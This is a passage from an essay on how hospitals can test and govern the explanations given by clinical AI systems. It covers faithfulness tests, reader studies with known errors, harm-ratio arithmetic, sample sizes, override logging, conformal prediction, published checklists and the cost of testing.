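
### Testing faithfulness

Faithfulness tests should come before the reader study because software can do most of the testing. For a heat map, the developer can run an erasure test, which compares how much the model's output changes when the reddest part of each X-ray is covered with how much it changes when a random part of the same size is covered instead. If the average change is 25 percentage points for the reddest part and 4 points for a random part, the map probably highlights something the model uses. If the changes are 6 and 5 points, the map has failed the test. The developer should repeat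 the test with a different covering, such as blurred tissue instead of a black square, because the model may react to the covering itself.

A harder test is to plant a fault in the model and see whether the explanation reveals it. The developer trains a copy of the model on X-rays in which most of the pneumonia cases carry a small mark, and confirms that the copy relies on the mark. If the explanation still highlights the lungs instead of the mark, it could also miss a real shortcut. For a language model, the programme can run a hint test, using a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the notes as the hint.

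An additive model's explanation needs less testing because it lists the contributions that the model adds to calculate its output. The programme should still check that the numbers on the screen add up to the output and that the curves keep their shape when the developer retrains the model.

Explanations should also be stable. To test this, Brankovic and colleagues suggest recalculating them on random samples of the data, for example 70% at a time, and training the model several times from different starting points. They note that two methods may highlight different vital signs, such as breathing rate and oxygen flow, that point to the same breathing problem. The difference matters little to a physician who wants to know which organ is failing, but it matters a lot to one looking for a mistyped value. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness, since a method can give the same wrong reason every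 time.

Hospitals may have to ask developers for technical tests of a system's explanations, because researchers often leave them out. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* covers systems that detect cognitive decline from speech. Only five of the studies it reviewed formally tested their explanations by technical means, and only one of those five measured faithfulness.

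### A reader study with known errors

The reader study should use the hospital's own reviewers and cases. To find cases, the hospital can run the model without letting its outputs affect care, which *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) calls "shadow mode". Physicians who have not seen the outputs then establish the correct diagnoses from the full charts. Comparing these diagnoses with the model's outputs gives the hospital a local error rate and real errors to use in the study.

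Some reviewers should see only the AI's output and others the same output with the explanation, so that the hospital can separate the explanation's effect from the effect of the AI's advice. The researchers should also record how long each case takes and report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* groups possible measures under six headings: understanding, trust, diagnostic accuracy, usefulness for action, clinicians' preferences and protection against automation bias. Diagnostic accuracy and protection against automation bias bear most directly on whether reviewers catch errors. Measures under the other four headings may help explain a result, but high scores on them shouldn't offset poor results on those two.

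Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. With the output alone, reviewers correct 30% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. With an explanation, they correct 40% of the errors and wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs. The table shows what would happen for 1,000 patients, 900 with correct outputs and 100 with wrong ones.

| | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
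| Correct outputs spoiled | 18 | 45 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 40 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 70 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 912 | 895 |

Joint accuracy is therefore 91.2% with the output alone and 89.5% with the explanation. The explanation helps reviewers catch more errors, but joint accuracy with it is slightly lower than the model's own 90%.

The explanation could still be the better choice, because some mistakes do more harm than others. It leaves 10 fewer errors uncorrected but leads reviewers to spoil 27 more correct outputs, so it is better if an uncorrected error does more than 2.7 times the harm of a spoiled correct output. Suppose a spoiled correct output counts as one unit of harm. If an uncorrected error does five times as much, the total is 18 + 5 × 70 = 368 units with the output alone and 45 + 5 × 60 = 345 with the explanation. If it does twice as much, the totals are 158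 and 165, and the output alone is better.

A ratio of five might be realistic if the model's uncorrected errors were mostly missed pneumonias and the spoiled outputs mostly led to unnecessary antibiotics. But a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a correct pneumonia alert also misses a pneumonia, and that counts as a spoiled output. If the uncorrected errors and the spoiled outputs contain a similar mix of missed cases and false alarms, the ratio is close to one. The programme should therefore calculate the results separately for alerts and non-alerts.

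### The error rate in the test set

A reader study usually needs a higher share of AI errors than real practice, or reviewers would spend most of their time on correct outputs. Suppose 30 clinicians each read 64 cases, and the AI is wrong on 24 (37.5%). Half the clinicians see only the output, and the other half also see the explanation. If they correct wrong outputs and spoil right ones at the rates above, 72.5% of decisions are right with the output alone and 74.4% with the explanation.

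The explanation now raises accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in the test set, although it would lower accuracy by 1.7 points at the hospital. Reviewers correct errors and wrongly change correct outputs at the same rates in both settings, but the test set contains more errors and fewer correct outputs. At those rates, the explanation raises accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 23% of the time.

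The researchers should therefore use the test set only to estimate how often reviewers correct the model's errors and how often they change correct outputs to wrong ones, and then apply those rates to the model's real accuracy with the formula for review. They should also choose the test set's errors at random from those found in shadow mode, because unusually obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are.

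This calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way in the study as at work. Clinicians who notice that the AI is wrong in more than a third of the study cases may become more suspicious and change more outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. A programme could check for this by giving some of the clinicians a set with the usual 10% of errors and comparing how often the two groups change correct outputs to wrong ones.

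### How many errors are enough?

A small study can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose each group of reviewers judges only 20 wrong outputs, and the group with the output alone corrects 6 while the group with the explanation corrects 8. The rates are still 30% and 40%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 15% to 52% and from about 22% to 61%, so the explanation might help reviewers correct many more errors, make no difference or lead them to correct fewer.

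To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the study would need about 350 judgments of wrong outputs in each group. The study with 30 clinicians would have 360, but they would all concern the same 24 errors. If several of those errors were easy to spot, adding clinicians would not correct for that. The researchers need many different errors as well as many clinicians, and an analysis that accounts for variation in both.

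Correct outputs matter just as much. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect on joint accuracy would run from about 3.7 points worse to 0.3 points better. Most of this uncertainty is about how often reviewers turn correct outputs into wrong decisions, because correct outputs make up 90% of real cases.

The harm calculation is uncertain too. If the true correction rate with the explanation were 35% rather than 40%, the explanation would be preferable only if an uncorrected error did more than 5.4 times the harm of a spoiled output. A hospital should report a range for this threshold, not just 2.7.

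### Setting acceptance limits

The committee should agree on the limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who like the explanation can choose the harm ratio that favours it. For the pneumonia model, an explanation might have to meet these conditions:

- At the agreed harm ratio, it does less total harm than the output alone.
- Reviewers spoil no more than a stated share of correct outputs.
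- Most reviews take less than three minutes.
- Results are not clearly worse for any important group of patients or type of error.

If the result is inconclusive, it is sensible for the committee to leave the explanation out until there is reasonable evidence of a benefit, because an explanation takes time to read and maintain. If the study rules out serious harm, a limited trial on the wards could provide that evidence.

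### Logging overrides and retesting

After adoption, the hospital should record each output, the versions of the model and explanation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override. Lekadir and colleagues recommend logging predictions and clinical decisions in a way that protects privacy. They also recommend periodic audits, for example every year, to look for worsening performance and changes in how clinicians make decisions.

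A hospital that logs only overrides would miss most of the errors that reach patients. In the example above, reviewers who saw only the output would override 48 of 1,000 outputs, 30 of them correctly. They would accept the other 952, of which 70 would be wrong. If the override rate later fell from 4.8% to 2%, the model might have improved, or reviewers might have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital has to examine some of the accepted outputs too. A random sample of 200 of these would contain about 15 errors.

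The patient's later progress may not show whether the AI or the first reviewer was right. A man who recovers after antibiotics may have had pneumonia or may have recovered for another reason. Independent physicians should therefore review the full chart without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

The hospital should retest after any change that could affect the output or its explanation, including a new scanner, a different cut-off or a new comparison group for feature scores. It can start by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases. If the outputs and explanations are almost the same, it probably does not need another reader study. If the explanations have changed, it should repeat the faithfulness tests first, even if accuracy is unchanged. A large change in the outputs or explanations justifies a new reader study, with cases the reviewers have not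 seen before.

Performance can also decline without an update, because patients, data and working habits change. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, recommend deciding in advance how often to report performance, which patient groups to examine separately and what decline should trigger action.

### When no explanation passes

If every explanation fails but reviewers do well with the output alone, the hospital can use the model without an explanation. If reviewers don't do well enough, the hospital can try other ways to show them which outputs need more attention.

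The simplest explanation is a calibrated probability. "Pneumonia, 55%" and "pneumonia, 97%" call for different amounts of checking, but only if the percentages match how often local patients turn out to have pneumonia. The hospital can check this with its shadow-mode cases and adjust the probabilities if necessary. In the study of chest X-ray heat maps at new hospitals, the network's confidence was a better guide to false alarms than the maps were, though still a weak one.

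Conformal prediction turns probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses that should include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model divides 100% among three possible main causes of respiratory failure, and the hospital wants the set to include the right one for 90% of patients. The method works in three steps:

1. The hospital takes 99 past patients who were not in the training data and records the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis.
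2. It ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. Suppose this is 22%.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 22%.

If the model gives the 71-year-old man 58% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 12% for COPD, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. For a patient with 93% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population, the probability the model assigns to his true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90.

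This guarantee is an average, so it can hide poor results for a particular group, such as patients on dialysis. The hospital can reduce this problem by calculating a separate cut-off for each important group, if it has enough patients. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from past ones. Prediction sets need a reader study too, because a fixed list of five diagnoses misled radiologists in one experiment.

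Software can warn the reviewer when a patient's data differ greatly from the training data, for example because the X-ray is of poor quality or the patient is much younger than those in the training set. This warning can't catch errors on patients who resemble those in the training data. An asthmatic patient with pneumonia would not have triggered it in the 1990s project, because the training data included many such patients.

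*Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (Pan, 2026) proposes a plan that combines several of these safeguards. Surgeons and pathologists would see a calibrated confidence level and a warning about unusual inputs. They would override the AI if its confidence was below a tested threshold, important data were missing, or the recommendation conflicted with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals. If the system failed, they would return to standard care. The plan is sensible, but the paper is a review article and does not test it.

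A second reader can also help, especially if the hospital uses one only for uncertain outputs. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 least certain outputs. A second reader could then look at 40% of the errors by checking a tenth of the cases. To keep the check independent, the second reader should make a diagnosis before seeing the first reader's decision.

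An explanation that failed overall might still help in the same 100 cases. The error rate there is 40%, well above the 23% threshold, so the explanation would lead reviewers to correct four more errors and wrongly change about two more correct outputs. The net gain is only about two correct decisions per 1,000 patients, and it depends on reviewers behaving as they did in the study, so the hospital would have to test this use separately.

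Another option is to limit the model to a task it does safely. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) describe ChestLink, an AI system approved in Europe in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only for healthy patients. They point out that this restriction prevents the system from learning from abnormal cases under clinicians' supervision. A hospital may accept this drawback to avoid the riskier cases.

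If none of these measures brings the expected harm below that of usual care, the hospital should refuse the system. It should measure usual care by its own clinicians' current results, since they make mistakes without AI too.

### What the published checklists cover

Three published checklists can help with parts of this procedure. CLIX-M, by Brankovic and colleagues, covers explanations specifically. FUTURE-AI, by Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, covers medical AI from design to monitoring. Its final version was published in the BMJ in 2025, but the details in the table come from the 2023 version. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, lists what researchers should report about small, early studies in which an AI system affects real care.

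| | CLIX-M | FUTURE-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 items | 30 recommendations | 27 items |
| Items on explanations | All | Two | None |
| What it covers about clinicians | Their ratings of an explanation's relevance, coherence and usefulness for action | The explanation's effect on their satisfaction, confidence and performance | Their agreement with the AI and their reasons for overriding it |
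| Basis | A qualitative study and earlier research | Agreement among 117 experts | Consultation with 151 experts |

CLIX-M covers explanations in the most detail, but none of its items calls for a reader study. Its measure of correctness compares explanations with an accepted answer, such as the area of an X-ray where the disease is. An explanation that accurately showed that a model relied on a chest tube would score badly on this measure. Its clinician ratings mainly measure plausibility, so a hospital that uses CLIX-M should add its own faithfulness tests.

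Clinical review can show that a model's pattern makes medical sense, but it can't show that the pattern is causal. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* describes a study in which clinicians compared a blood glucose model's decisions with standard protocols and researchers checked its thresholds against the medical literature. The paper concludes that the patterns reflected real clinical mechanisms and not coincidental correlations, which is a stronger claim than these checks can support.

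FUTURE-AI comes closest to the procedure described here. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to test an explanation's correctness by computer and then its effect on users, including whether it makes them too confident. But the 2023 version rates this testing only as "recommended", even for tools in clinical use, while "highly" recommending logging and periodic audits. It also doesn't specify how to design the user test, so a study in which the AI was always right could meet the recommendation.

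DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for early clinical studies of AI, has no item on interpretability. Some of its experts argued that an output's clinical value may not depend on whether anyone can interpret it, and the group knew of no generally accepted way to measure interpretability. Vasey and colleagues say the omission reflects a need for more research, not a lack of interest. The checklist is still useful for monitoring because it covers when and why users depart from the AI's recommendations. Vasey and colleagues also warn that early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works.

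*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* points to two other guidelines for a full randomised trial. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan, and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including how users interacted with the system and an analysis of its errors.

None of these checklists can certify that an explanation works. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and plan a wider expert consultation and field tests. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* states that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

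### Cost and workload

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it takes too much of clinicians' time. At two minutes a case, the study with 30 clinicians would take 64 hours, not counting the time physicians spend establishing the correct diagnoses. Reading explanations also takes time in daily use. In the 2021 test of the Epic sepsis model, one extra minute for each hospital stay with an alert would have added 116 hours.

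Yang and colleagues acknowledge that governance can lead to excessive paperwork and burden some organisations more than others. They propose matching oversight to the system's autonomy and the possible consequences for patients. A hospital could reserve the full procedure for decisions with serious consequences and use a short check for software that, for example, sorts images before a radiologist reads all of them.

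Raz and colleagues argue that requiring every system to provide explanations would exclude some of the best ones, and that health providers under time pressure often care more about accuracy and efficiency than about explanations. This is a good argument against a blanket requirement, but it also supports testing. If a study shows that the output alone works better, the hospital has a reason to remove the explanation and save its clinicians time. In the example, the output alone did work better unless uncorrected errors were much more harmful.

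Hospitals may already be doing much of this work, but less systematically. Raz and colleagues describe physicians who test the AI's quality by using it, learning where it is good enough and where it gives too many alerts. This also takes clinicians' time, and it exposes patients to the errors clinicians learn from. It is more likely to catch errors that are easy to notice, such as false alarms, than missed disease.

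Small hospitals have the strongest case for an exemption, because they may not have 30 suitable reviewers. FUTURE-AI dropped a proposal that outside organisations should carry out clinical evaluations, partly because it would be impractical where resources are limited. Instead of being exempted, several hospitals could share one reader study, and each could combine its results with the model's accuracy on local patients. This would be much cheaper, but it assumes that reviewers at all the hospitals correct wrong outputs and spoil right ones at similar rates. A hospital whose reviewers have much less experience with the decision would need at least a small study of its own.

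Updates add to the cost of testing. According to Raz and colleagues, organisations almost always avoid retraining or revalidating a system after deployment because reassessment is expensive. A fixed set of test cases makes the first check after an update fairly cheap, and the purchase contract can require the developer to pay for further tests. If neither the developer nor the hospital will pay to retest a changed explanation, the hospital should switch the explanation off, since its earlier test results may no longer apply.
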